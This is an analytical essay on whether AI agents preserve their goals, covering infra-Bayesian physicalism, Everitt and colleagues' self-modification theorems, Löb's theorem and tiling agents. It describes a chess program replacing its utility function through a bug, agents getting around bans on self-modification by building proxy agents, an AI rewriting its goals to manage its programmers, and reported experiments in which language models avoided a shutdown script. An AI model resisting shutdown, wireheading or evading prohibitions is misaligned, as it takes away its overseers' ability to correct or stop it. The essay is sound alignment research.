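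With several programs, the transform describes the physical world by the set of answer sheets that the world leaves open, where each sheet lists one answer per program. If every sheet in the set gives 63 for 7 × 9, something in the world has computed 7 × 9, perhaps a calculator or a person. If the sheets give different answers for 7 × 9, nothing in the world depends on the result.

An agent in this framework uses its own source code to locate itself in the world. To decide whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it checks whether, under that hypothesis, anything in the world depends on which hand its program would lift if given a red room as input. If so, the program runs on that input somewhere, and the agent can expect to see a red room. This test serves the same purpose as the bridge hypotheses that Bensinger wanted. It also lets the agent represent damage to itself.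 Once an anvil has crushed Cai's circuits, Cai's program is no longer running, because no tile depends on what it would output next.

To state a goal about diamonds, the designer chooses a theory of physics in which diamond can be defined, such as non-relativistic quantum mechanics, and writes a program that simulates it. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the corresponding simulation. Kosoy and Appel work this out in detail for gliders in a cellular automaton, and the same construction would work for Cai. If tiles turn out to consist of smaller cells, Cai can ask whether the behaviour of those cells depends on the outputs of the program that contains the old laws for tiles. If it does, grey tiles still exist in the sense that matters to Cai. Kosoy and Appel had not yet found a solution for theories of physics that involve chance.

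The designer still has to choose the theory. Kosoy and Appel point out that different definitions of diamond may agree in our universe and differ in others, and that none of them is *the* right one. The carbon-14 question therefore arises when the designer writes the program, before the agent has discovered anything. When a reader doubted that the physical states helped solve the problem, Kosoy replied that the framework solves it by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. Whether that is a solution depends on whether the designer can express the goal as a program.

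### The monotonicity condition

The original framework restricted an agent's preferences so that it could never consider an outcome worse because the universe ran additional computations. In Kosoy's example, an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both, through different copies of itself, as the best.

The restriction arises because the bridge transform can establish that the world runs a certain program but never that it doesn't, since a closer look might reveal details that depend on further programs. Suppose that the red room is torture, with a loss of 20 (loss is utility with the sign reversed), that seeing neither room has a loss of 10, and that the other possibilities also have lower losses than the red room. If a world seems to run neither room's program, the agent can't rule out that it runs the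 one for the red room. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it assigns that world a loss of 20 too. It therefore gains nothing by escaping from torture into non-existence, whatever loss the designer assigned to non-existence.

Kosoy and Appel called the consequences strange. The destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and creating a separate world can never do harm, even if its inhabitants are miserable. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies are never a loss. They noted that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. One commenter asked how the framework could describe humans, who easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy answered that she did not know. She and Appel had suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, that an agent can never be certain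 that death is final, or that we should accept the result. A year later, Kosoy still described the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the formalism.

The condition would also undermine part of Bensinger's argument. Cai protects its hardware to make grey tiles, and gives it up when that makes more tiles. Under monotonicity, a selfish agent must rank its own death last whatever else it wants, so we can infer little about its other goals from its self-protection.

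*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a second, "conservative" version of the transform. Roughly, this version starts from the possibilities in which the world determines as few computational facts as the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis can now include the claim that the universe does not run a particular program, so an agent can prefer an empty world to a terrible one.

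The conservative version loses a property of the original transform, under which an agent that narrows its beliefs about physics and programs never has to add a possibility about what the world runs. Suppose a program has two possible outputs and the physical world has only one possible state. Under the conservative transform, an agent that is completely ignorant of the output concludes with confidence that the world does not run the program. If the agent then becomes certain of the output, it concludes that the world does run the program. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining gap, so it is not yet clear whether they were right. The formal guarantees also assume that nothing has corrupted the agent's memory, which is a large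 assumption for an agent that the world can rewrite. An earlier extension of the framework, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, had called it "somewhat tentative".

### What each kind of preference can express

A jeweller who wants a diamond on a particular table can easily describe that goal in physical terms, because place, quantity and material are physical facts. The goal is harder to state in terms of computations, because the universe runs the program for diamond chemistry if a real diamond forms, but may also run it if somebody simulates a diamond accurately enough on a computer. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a physicalist agent cares how the world runs a computation only insofar as this affects which other computations it runs. A diamond maximiser of this kind might therefore satisfy its goal by filling a data centre with simulated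 diamonds. The designer could try to rule this out by including the table, the room and the customer in the program, but each addition makes the program longer and easier to get wrong.

For other goals, this indifference to material is an advantage. Someone who wants a friend to have a good life may not mind whether the friend's mind runs on neurons or chips, and may want the preference to survive any discovery about what neurons are. Preferences about computations express this directly, even for friends the agent will never observe. They also give all agents the same set of outcomes to value, so it is clear what it means for a person and a machine to want the same thing. Preferences about physical states don't provide a shared set of outcomes when the person and the machine believe in different physics.

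The two approaches also differ in how they treat copies. Kosoy told Filan that there is no fact about how many times the universe runs a program on a given input. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is hard to say whether one server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors is one copy or two. An agent in her framework does not have to decide, but it also cannot prefer ten identical happy lives to one. A preference about physical states can depend on how many there are, provided the designer specifies what to count. For Cai, the difference would be serious if two separate regions of the grid had identical histories, because under Kosoy's framework ten grey tiles in each region would be worth no more than ten in just one of them.

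### When the goal unit is part of the old physics

An agent's description of itself can go out of date, just as its description of diamonds can. Cai might believe that a block of twelve tiles holds its goal, then learn that tiles consist of cells and that the value it reads from the block also depends on cells in a neighbouring tile. "My goal unit" then no longer refers to anything with a clear boundary. Similarly, a computer might believe that its goal is a string of bits at a certain address, then learn that the bits are voltage ranges, that the processor usually reads a temporary copy, and that a separate controller corrects the copy before use.

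If a designer had written "protect these twelve tiles" into Cai's utility function, Cai would need a rule for translating that goal into its new model of physics, with all the difficulties of translating "diamond". An agent that values its hardware only as a means is better placed, because it can use the new model to find which physical changes would alter its later choices, and protect whatever it finds. It can do this with any theory that predicts its actions, and it needs no fixed boundary around the goal unit.

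However, the agent can evaluate those altered choices only if its main goal already has a meaning in the new model. De Blanc observed that an agent has to resolve an ontological crisis before it can plan towards its goal, and deciding what to protect is a kind of planning. Premise 3 requires the agent to judge futures by its present preferences, but during an ontology change those preferences may give every future the same value.

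Rebinding the goal also changes the goal unit. When a diamond maximiser replaces "count the type-6 objects" with "count the nuclei with six protons", it rewrites its own utility function, which a stable agent is supposed to avoid. The old function returns 0 for every world of quantum fields, so by that function the rewrite has no benefit in any of them and could only do harm in the few remaining worlds made of classical atoms. An agent that protected the exact text of its goal would therefore refuse the correction and keep sending signals to the imaginary world outside the giant computer.

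Natural latents may help with part of this. Suppose that the hardware stores the goal on three chips, that each chip is enough to recover it, and that the chips have nothing else in common. The content of the goal is then a natural latent, and the theorem on natural latents implies that any later theory that explains why the chips agree must contain that content, even if it describes the chips differently. But this preserves only the text of the goal. If the text is "Count the type-6 objects", the agent would still have to decide what "type-6 objects" refers to.

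Kosoy and Appel's agents identify themselves with a program, so they do not need to specify where their hardware begins and ends. A revision to physics can change where a circuit's boundary lies without changing the source code that the circuit runs. The program has to stay the same, however, because an agent that improves its own code no longer runs the program by which it recognised itself. Kosoy and Appel left uncertainty about the agent's own source code to future work.

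## Why an agent would protect the hardware that holds its goals

Even if an agent's goal keeps its meaning through every revision of physics, the agent has a reason to protect its goal unit only if it applies that goal to decisions about itself. Premise 3 requires it to do so, which means recognising that its future actions depend on its hardware and judging the resulting futures by its current preferences. An agent can do either without the other, and the two failures lead to different behaviour.

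### Omohundro's argument

The idea that agents protect their goals predates Cai. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that persist unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a tendency to preserve their own goals.

The argument is that a single self-modification can affect how well an agent does for the rest of its existence. More efficient algorithms will help it, while an accidental change to its goal will make it do worse by the standard of its earlier goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of Omohundro's lecture on the paper, describes an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. This is worse for the books than if the agent had broken down, because it now uses its abilities against them. An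 agent that foresees this will study itself closely before changing anything and will guard its utility function.

Omohundro also expected such agents to write their goals down clearly. Designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, where a later change could easily disturb it. An agent that expects its later versions to modify themselves has a reason to state its present goal explicitly, so that those versions can serve it. It might therefore build a separate goal unit even if its designers never gave it one.

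In the talk, Omohundro doubted that prohibitions would stop an agent from changing itself. A designer could put a barrier around the agent's machine code, or make the agent feel something like nausea at the thought of changing it, but a capable agent would look for a way around either obstacle if the change would serve its goals. It could build a second agent to do the forbidden computations, or add a layer of interpreted code on top of its own and modify that instead. Cai's reason for refusing a harmful change also applies to such workarounds. If rewiring its goal unit would lead to 100 fewer grey tiles, so would handing its work to a machine with the same new goal.

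Omohundro thought that self-improving agents would remove inconsistencies from their preferences, because others could exploit those inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste time and energy. To stop, an agent has to reverse or drop one of the three preferences, but it does not yet have a utility function it could use to choose which. Goal preservation cannot guide that choice, so the argument for goal preservation applies fully only to an agent whose preferences are already consistent.

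### Choosing the next policy or the next utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for situations where it fails. They started from the cybernetic model and gave each action two parts:

a_t = (ǎ_t, π_(t+1)).

The first part, ǎ_t, acts on the world, for example by turning a tile grey. The second part selects the policy that will choose the agent's next action. An agent that merely learns from experience does not modify itself in this sense, because its policy already specified how it would respond to that experience. To leave itself alone, an agent selects its present policy again. (Strictly, it selects a name for a policy, such as the text of a program. If every policy could choose among all policies directly, the set of policies would have to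 be larger than itself.)

In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, u_(t+1), and its next policy is the optimal one for that function. This corresponds to rewiring the goal unit. The two versions are similar because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that equals 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. Changing the goal unit can therefore produce any change in behaviour.

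The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and it is multiplied by γ, a number below 1, for every step further into the future. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which requires a utility of 1 at every step.

### Three ways to value a self-modification

Let h be the history so far and h′ the history after the action a_t and the percept that follows it. Everitt and colleagues compared three definitions of the value of an action, where E stands for the expected value given the agent's beliefs:

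- hedonistic: Q(h, a_t) = E[u_(t+1)(h′) + γ · V(h′; π)]
- ignorant: Q(h, a_t) = E[u_t(h′) + γ · V(h′; π)]
- realistic: Q(h, a_t) = E[u_t(h′) + γ · V(h′; π_(t+1))]

V is the value of everything that comes later. The symbol after the semicolon is the policy the agent expects to follow later. It is the present policy π in the first two definitions and the newly installed policy π_(t+1) in the third. The ignorant and realistic agents keep using u_t to score every later step, while the hedonistic agent scores each step with whatever utility function it will have by then.

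Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess program that plays through a text interface. Its reward depends on legal moves and wins, and its designer expects it to look for good moves. Instead, the program discovers a bug that lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. From then on it gets a perfect score however it plays. Everitt and colleagues proved that such a change is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because it achieves the highest value any plan can have, 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and it may be hard for people to stop it.

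An ignorant agent has no reason to modify itself or to avoid doing so. It expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions even if it installs a different one, so it assigns the same value to two actions with the same immediate effect on the world, even if one of them wrecks its circuits. Cartesian agents are typically ignorant in this sense. But Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still maximise the ignorant value. Premise 1 therefore does not guarantee the first part of premise 3. The agent must also use its knowledge of its hardware when it selects actions.

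Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent such as Cai starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic definition, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good as the first policy would have chosen, judged by the original utility function. Suppose Cai considers a successor that behaves exactly as Cai does now, except that after one unlikely percept it would make one fewer grey tile. If that percept has a probability of 1%, installing the successor lowers the expected number of tiles by 0.01. Keeping the present policy avoids this loss, so an optimal Cai never installs the successor. The proof assumes that every percept has a probability above zero, so every such flaw lowers expected utility.

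With realistic values, the chess program would leave the bug alone, because a version of itself that scored 1 for any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly a tautology that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since its value function measures exactly that. Their theorem also shows that the agent keeps doing well by that function after any number of self-modifications, however it breaks ties. Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents.

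Cai can still adopt a program that does the same things by a different method, but it has no reason to adopt a worse one, so the designer need not write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage because some self-modifications are useful, and it might be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those. This is probably their most encouraging result for a designer who hopes to avoid hand-coding.

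### What the theorem assumes

The agent in the theorem knows exactly what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues hoped that later work would drop this assumption and have the agent learn the consequences instead, since an agent that misjudges a change can still ruin itself.

In the model, only the agent can change itself, so the theorem does not cover changes to Cai's goal unit caused by heat or stray gliders. But the realistic way of valuing the future gives Cai the same reason to guard its goal unit against them as it has to guard its sensor.

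The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent's own choices produce. A later policy may behave badly after an action the agent would never have chosen. An embedded agent can end up in such a history if, for example, a motor fault makes it move the wrong way.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that neither the agent's percepts nor its utility depends on its modifications. They call the assumption about percepts mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It is a substantial assumption for an agent made of tiles, because anything else on the grid could react to the contents of the goal unit.

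Finally, the agent chooses its action in the world and its modification separately. It can do whatever it wants to the tiles while keeping its goals intact, so it never has to risk its goals to gain an advantage. Real upgrades may require that risk.

### A pill that might change the goal

Suppose that Cai expects to turn 100 tiles grey. A pill would double its output, but with probability p it would also rewire the goal unit, after which Cai would want white tiles and make no grey ones. If Cai is realistic and takes the pill, the number of grey tiles it expects is

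(1 − p) × 200 + p × 0 = 200(1 − p).

| Chance of rewiring | Realistic Cai expects | Ignorant Cai expects | Hedonistic Cai expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 grey | 200 grey | 140 grey + 60 white = 200 |
| 0.5 | 100 grey | 200 grey | 100 grey + 100 white = 200 |
| 0.6 | 80 grey | 200 grey | 80 grey + 120 white = 200 |

The realistic Cai takes the pill at p = 0.3, is indifferent at p = 0.5, and refuses it at p = 0.6. The ignorant Cai always takes it, because it assumes it will keep making grey tiles. The hedonistic Cai also always takes it, because it counts white tiles as successes in the futures where it wants white tiles. If white tiles took half the effort, the hedonistic Cai would expect 200(1 − p) + 400p successes and prefer the pill most likely to rewire it. The ignorant Cai would still expect 200.

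The risk Cai would accept also depends on what it would do once rewired. If the rewired Cai wanted pale tiles of any kind and still made 60 grey ones, the expected total would be 200(1 − p) + 60p, and a realistic Cai would accept a risk of up to about 71%. If the rewired Cai made no grey tiles and also painted over 50 existing ones, the expected total would be 200(1 − p) − 50p, and a realistic Cai would accept a risk of at most 40%.

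A hand-coded ban on changes to the goal unit would make Cai refuse the pill at p = 0.3 and forgo 40 tiles. A rule permitting any change that doubles output would make Cai accept the pill at p = 0.6 and lose 20 tiles. Cai does better without either rule because it weighs protecting the goal unit against other ways of getting grey tiles.

A designer who wants stable values may not like the trades Cai makes. Suppose Cai can take ten of these pills before it starts work, each with p = 0.3. Each pill multiplies the expected total by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so Cai takes all ten and expects 100 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 2,900 grey tiles. The chance that its goal survives all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Cai will almost certainly end up wanting white tiles, even though it understood the pills correctly and chose according to its present preferences.

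The result depends on the exact utility function. If Cai's utility were the square root of the number of grey tiles, each pill would multiply its expected utility by √2 × 0.7, or about 0.99, and Cai would refuse the first one. Both functions increase with the number of grey tiles, so a designer who thought only about the colour might not notice the difference.

### Goals that refer to the goal unit

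Omohundro mentions an agent whose utility is how long its stored utility function equals zero. This agent does best by overwriting that function. Omohundro called the example very obscure and doubted that anyone would want to build one, but less peculiar goals can have the same structure.

Suppose the designers tell Cai to make as many tiles as possible match *whatever colour the goal unit names*. The unit currently names grey, and Cai could turn 100 tiles grey. But 5,000 tiles on the grid are already black. If Cai replaces "grey" with "black" in its goal unit, those 5,000 tiles match immediately.

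Cai has made no error. It understands its hardware and judges the future by its present preference, which is for tiles that match the unit. Rewiring the unit changes which tiles count as successes, so Cai has no reason to preserve the unit's current contents. Premise 3 holds, but the preference for grey still does not last. The outcome resembles a hedonistic agent's, but a better value function would not help because the problem is the goal itself. Everitt and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that utility does not depend on modifications.

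Adding a date to the goal removes the incentive to overwrite the goal unit. "Whatever colour the goal unit named on Cai's first day" always refers to grey, so Cai gains nothing by overwriting the unit now. Cai has a reason to protect the unit as a record, along with any backups or photographs that show which colour it named that day. If every record decayed, the goal would still refer to grey, but Cai would no longer know that.

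In Omohundro's example, a chess robot must maximize the number in its register of won games. It can increase the number without playing, much as Cai could paint its lens. Omohundro's remedy is again to give the agent a goal about the world. This works for the register, but a designer may have reason to keep some reference to the goal unit, since a fixed goal leaves no room for later correction.

### When changing a goal serves it

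Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation and says they all arise because a utility function exists physically. The first covers goals about the stored function itself, like the one that rewards a stored value of zero.

The second case arises because the function takes up space. Suppose half of Cai's goal unit holds detailed preferences about blue tiles, which Cai has never seen. Deleting these preferences would free enough memory to make 5 more grey tiles. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that blue tiles will turn up, and that Cai would then lose the equivalent of 200 grey tiles by lacking the preferences. The expected loss from deletion is 2 grey tiles and the gain is 5, so Cai deletes the preferences. Omohundro thought such cases were unlikely.

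The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, applies when other agents may be able to read the utility function. An agent could add a desire for revenge to its function, even though taking revenge would set back its other goals, and show the changed function to a potential attacker. If the attacker believes what it sees, the agent may never have to take revenge.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extended this reasoning to trust, bargaining and blackmail. They imagine an AI that cares only about paperclips and whose programmers have begun to fear it. The AI could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared being turned off, and they would probably realise this. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips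 and to the programmers' desires. By its old utility function, this is a good decision because the AI expects to make more paperclips this way.

Cai could be in a similar position if a neighbour wants white tiles and can read Cai's goal unit. If the unit gives weight only to grey tiles, the neighbour interferes and Cai makes 40 of them. If the unit gives grey and white equal weight, the neighbour leaves Cai alone, and Cai makes 70 of each. Cai currently values only grey tiles, so by Cai's present preferences, changing the unit to equal weights is worth 70 − 40 = 30 tiles.

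This seems paradoxical, because if the modified Cai's behaviour produces more grey tiles, Cai could apparently just behave that way and keep its old goal. Miller and colleagues answer that in some situations the best behaviour includes changing the utility function. The neighbour responds to the contents of the goal unit, so acting like an agent with different contents is not enough. Cai could try to fake the reading. If a successful fake earned 100 grey tiles and a detected one earned none, Cai would prefer faking to a real change only if the chance of success was above 70%.

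Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent should change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its current one, which agrees with premise 3. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not apply, because the neighbour's reaction is a percept that depends on the modification. After the change, Cai has the same kind of reason to protect its new goal as it had to protect the old one. In the paperclip story, the modified AI searches itself for any hidden mechanism that might restore its original utility function.

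Miller and colleagues expect a few powerful neighbours to cause some changes of this kind. They expect intense competition among similar agents to cause many more, until little of the original goal remains. An agent far stronger than everything around it would have little reason to make such changes. The stability of Cai's values may therefore depend on who else is on the grid and whether they can see into its goal unit.

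### The timing problem

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with the example of a madman who wants to start a nuclear war and intends to press the necessary button. His intentions are coherent, even if he has no good reason to press it.

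Suppose that on Monday Cai stops wanting grey tiles, and on Tuesday it makes none. Cai then fails to serve its old goal, but it no longer has that goal. Southan and colleagues argue that Cai never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time, so dropping the goal was not irrational. They claim only that means-rationality permits an agent either to keep its goals or to drop them, not that agents will drop their goals or that keeping a goal is useless for achieving it.

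The natural objection, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Cai goes wrong on Monday, while it still wants grey tiles. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* raised it with a version of the paper's own example, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if it does not take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it has failed yet, and that this is true of Marian on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and does not press the button.

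The critic seems right about Marian if her goal is that the wall should end up blue, but a goal can take other forms. In another example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her, and she abandons the goal the night before a friend offers her some. If she counts every cake she declines as a failure, abandoning the goal leads to one failure and keeping it to none. If she counts only failures that occur while she has the goal, neither choice leads to a failure, and she may do either. In the discussion, Southan described an agent of this second kind, which evaluates the future by its current goal but doesn't care whether that goal fails once it has abandoned it.

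Another commenter set out the alternatives as formulas. An agent may maximise the expected sum of V_now(s_t), where s_t is the state of the world at time t and V_now is the agent's present way of valuing states. Or it may maximise the expected sum of V_t(s_t), where V_t is its way of valuing states at time t. The first formula gives the realistic agent, and the second gives an agent that would like to adopt goals that are very easy to satisfy. The commenter knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals. Southan agreed that AI systems might plausibly have preferences of the first kind, but said this would be an additional assumption, which proponents of Omohundro's argument may not want to make about every possible superintelligence.

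Bensinger can make that assumption because he is describing a design. Cai's utility function counts grey tiles in every possible world, including those in which Cai has stopped wanting them, and Cai uses it to compare all its options. But Southan and colleagues show that the second part of premise 3 does not follow merely from an agent being rational and having a goal, so a designer has to build it in. Everitt and colleagues took much the same view, writing that the agent must know to judge the future by its current utility function.

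The agent must also look far enough ahead to have a reason to protect its goal. A third commenter imagined a paperclip maximiser that values only the paperclips it makes in the next step. Two actions each produce 10 paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. The agent has no reason to prefer either action. An agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make chooses the action that leaves its goal alone. Southan replied that the timing problem does not depend on this short-sightedness, but a designer who wants Cai to guard its goal unit still has to avoid making Cai short-sighted.

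### Goals chosen at random and agents with several goals

If nobody knows what an agent wants, the argument that it would preserve its goals has to be statistical. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow found a bias towards preserving those desires, and two other biases, and concluded that these at best weakly support the claim that superintelligent machines would by default cause an existential catastrophe.

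An agent can be biased towards keeping its desires without being guaranteed to keep them. Suppose that an agent values each of four outcomes, A, B, C and D, at a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If it keeps its desires, it can choose between A and B tomorrow. If it gives them up, its successor will toss a coin between C and D. The agent keeps its desires if the better of A and B is worth more to it than the average of C and D, which happens with probability 17/24, or about 71%. The other 29% of agents rationally give up their desires, because they value the coin toss more. If the coin toss were between A and B instead, no agent would do better by giving up its desires.

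*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the usual case for convergent goals needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and considers accounts based on probability and on fit. Cai's pill shows why the choice of account matters. At p = 0.3, the pill raises the expected number of grey tiles from 100 to 140. But if Cai's goal is to make at least 100 grey tiles, the pill lowers the probability of success from 100% to 70%, and if the goal is at least 150, the pill raises it from 0 to 70%. A complete utility function settles whether the pill promotes Cai's goal, but the statement that Cai wants grey tiles does not.

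Real agents may also want several things at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. His point is about power, but it applies equally to preserving goals. Suppose that Cai's utility is the number of grey tiles, plus a bonus of W if its designers decide what goes into its goal unit. The designers ask to replace "grey" with "white". By Cai's present preferences, refusing is worth 100 and agreeing is worth W, so it agrees if W is above 100.

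Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar criticism of the argument that agents will resist being turned off. Staying on may help with one goal and hinder another, so the argument is incomplete without an account of the agent's goals and how much weight each has. Thorstad also examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will reliably act to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 10% chance if it interferes, and the agent makes 100 grey tiles if it stays on and none otherwise. Interfering raises the expected total from 50 to 90. One of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering, not about the interference itself. Everitt and colleagues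 similarly assume that utility depends on the world and never on the modification, so neither result describes an agent that dislikes tampering for its own sake.

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about how they respond to shutdown, but little about whether they protect their goals. Thorstad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. The models may have been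 trying to finish the task, or they may have misunderstood which instruction took priority. Schlatter and colleagues did not offer any model a change to its goals, so the test cannot show whether a model would judge such a change by its existing goals.

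## Whether an agent can verify the changes it makes to itself

Cai may want to keep its goal but still install a program that doesn't preserve it. Premise 4 requires the agent to judge correctly what a change to its hardware would do, and the 2016 theorem for ideal agents assumed that it could. Changes that make an agent more capable are the ones it has most reason to want, and they are also the hardest to judge.

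### Approving a more capable successor

Suppose engineers offer Cai a processor that examines plans a thousand times faster than Cai does now. Cai could try to check the upgraded program by simulating it, but simulating one minute of its thinking would take Cai most of a day, and Cai would have to repeat this for every situation the program might meet. A chess player has the same difficulty with a stronger opponent. She can be confident that a grandmaster will beat her without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves, because if she could predict them all, she would play as well herself.

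Cai therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, for instance that all its actions will be aimed at getting more grey tiles. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's term for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals intelligently without predicting exactly what it will do. They point out that classical Bayesian decision theory is badly suited to studying this because it assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would gain nothing from a faster processor.

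Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled the problem with "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest model uses proofs, and a single proof can cover infinitely many situations, which no simulation can do. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle for agents that rely on proofs.

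### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Write □A for "there is a proof of A in S". Proofs are finite strings of symbols, which arithmetic can encode as numbers, so □A is itself a statement that S can express. Löb's theorem is:

if S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

A proof system S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only when S can also prove A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot establish its own reliability about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

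The proof needs three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists:

- necessitation: if S proves A, then S proves □A;
- axiom K: □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- axiom 4: □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then A". The steps are:

1. S proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → A), because that is how ψ was built.
2. Necessitation and axiom K turn this into □ψ → (□□ψ → □A).
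3. Axiom 4 gives □ψ → □□ψ, so □ψ → □A.
4. Suppose that S proves □A → A. With step 3, this gives □ψ → A.
5. By step 1, □ψ → A is equivalent to ψ. S therefore proves ψ and, by necessitation, □ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give A.

If A is the statement 0 = 1, then □A → A means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a consistent S cannot prove this, because it could then also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

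### How the theorem blocks approval

Suppose Cai takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe, meaning that it will not reduce the final number of grey tiles. The proposed successor follows the same rule and uses the same system, but finds proofs much faster. Cai considers an arbitrary action b:

1. If the successor takes b, it has found a proof in S that b is safe, so □Safe(b) is true.
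2. To approve the successor, Cai must get from □Safe(b) to Safe(b).
3. For that, S has to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if it also proves Safe(b).

Cai needs step 3 for every action b, because it does not know which actions the successor will choose. But if S proved step 3 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including painting the whole grid black. Cai can approve a successor only if it can check the successor's actions one by one, so it cannot approve one much more capable than itself.

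Refusing the upgrade does not help, because tomorrow's Cai will also act on proofs in S, so today's Cai has no better grounds for approving its own continued operation. The difficulty remains for reasoners with bounded time and memory, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for them too.

A natural response is to relax the rule so that the agent may act once it has proved that a proof exists. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why this seems reasonable. For each number g, S can prove that S proves "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". Either g does not encode such a proof, which a finite calculation confirms, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S cannot prove the general statement that no g encodes such a proof. It seems that an agent that knows there is a proof for every case should be able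 to act as if it had the general proof.

Suppose Cai accepts either a proof of A or a proof of □A. Its successor will do the same, so Cai may learn only that "A or □A" holds. That should be enough, but the relaxed rule does not cover it. Adding a rule for this case creates another case like it. By Löb's theorem, no consistent extension of S can allow the general step from "the extended system proves A" to A.

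### Ways round the theorem and what they cost

Cai can approve a successor that uses a weaker logical system. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the assumption that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same assumption about S₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in S₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in S₉, because it assumes that proofs in S₉ are reliable. But the tenth successor reasons in S₀ and can't approve any successor. Each upgrade leaves the agent with a weaker logical system, though an agent should become better at reasoning as it improves.

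An agent could also trust its successors without grounds. Demski and Garrabrant report that such agents tend to be consistent but unsound, and may put a task off forever. Suppose Cai must press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it leaves the button alone because it believes a later Cai will press it. No single day refutes this belief, and Cai never presses the button. Unlike Mennen's procrastinating agent, which expected a better result from each delay, this Cai gains nothing by waiting.

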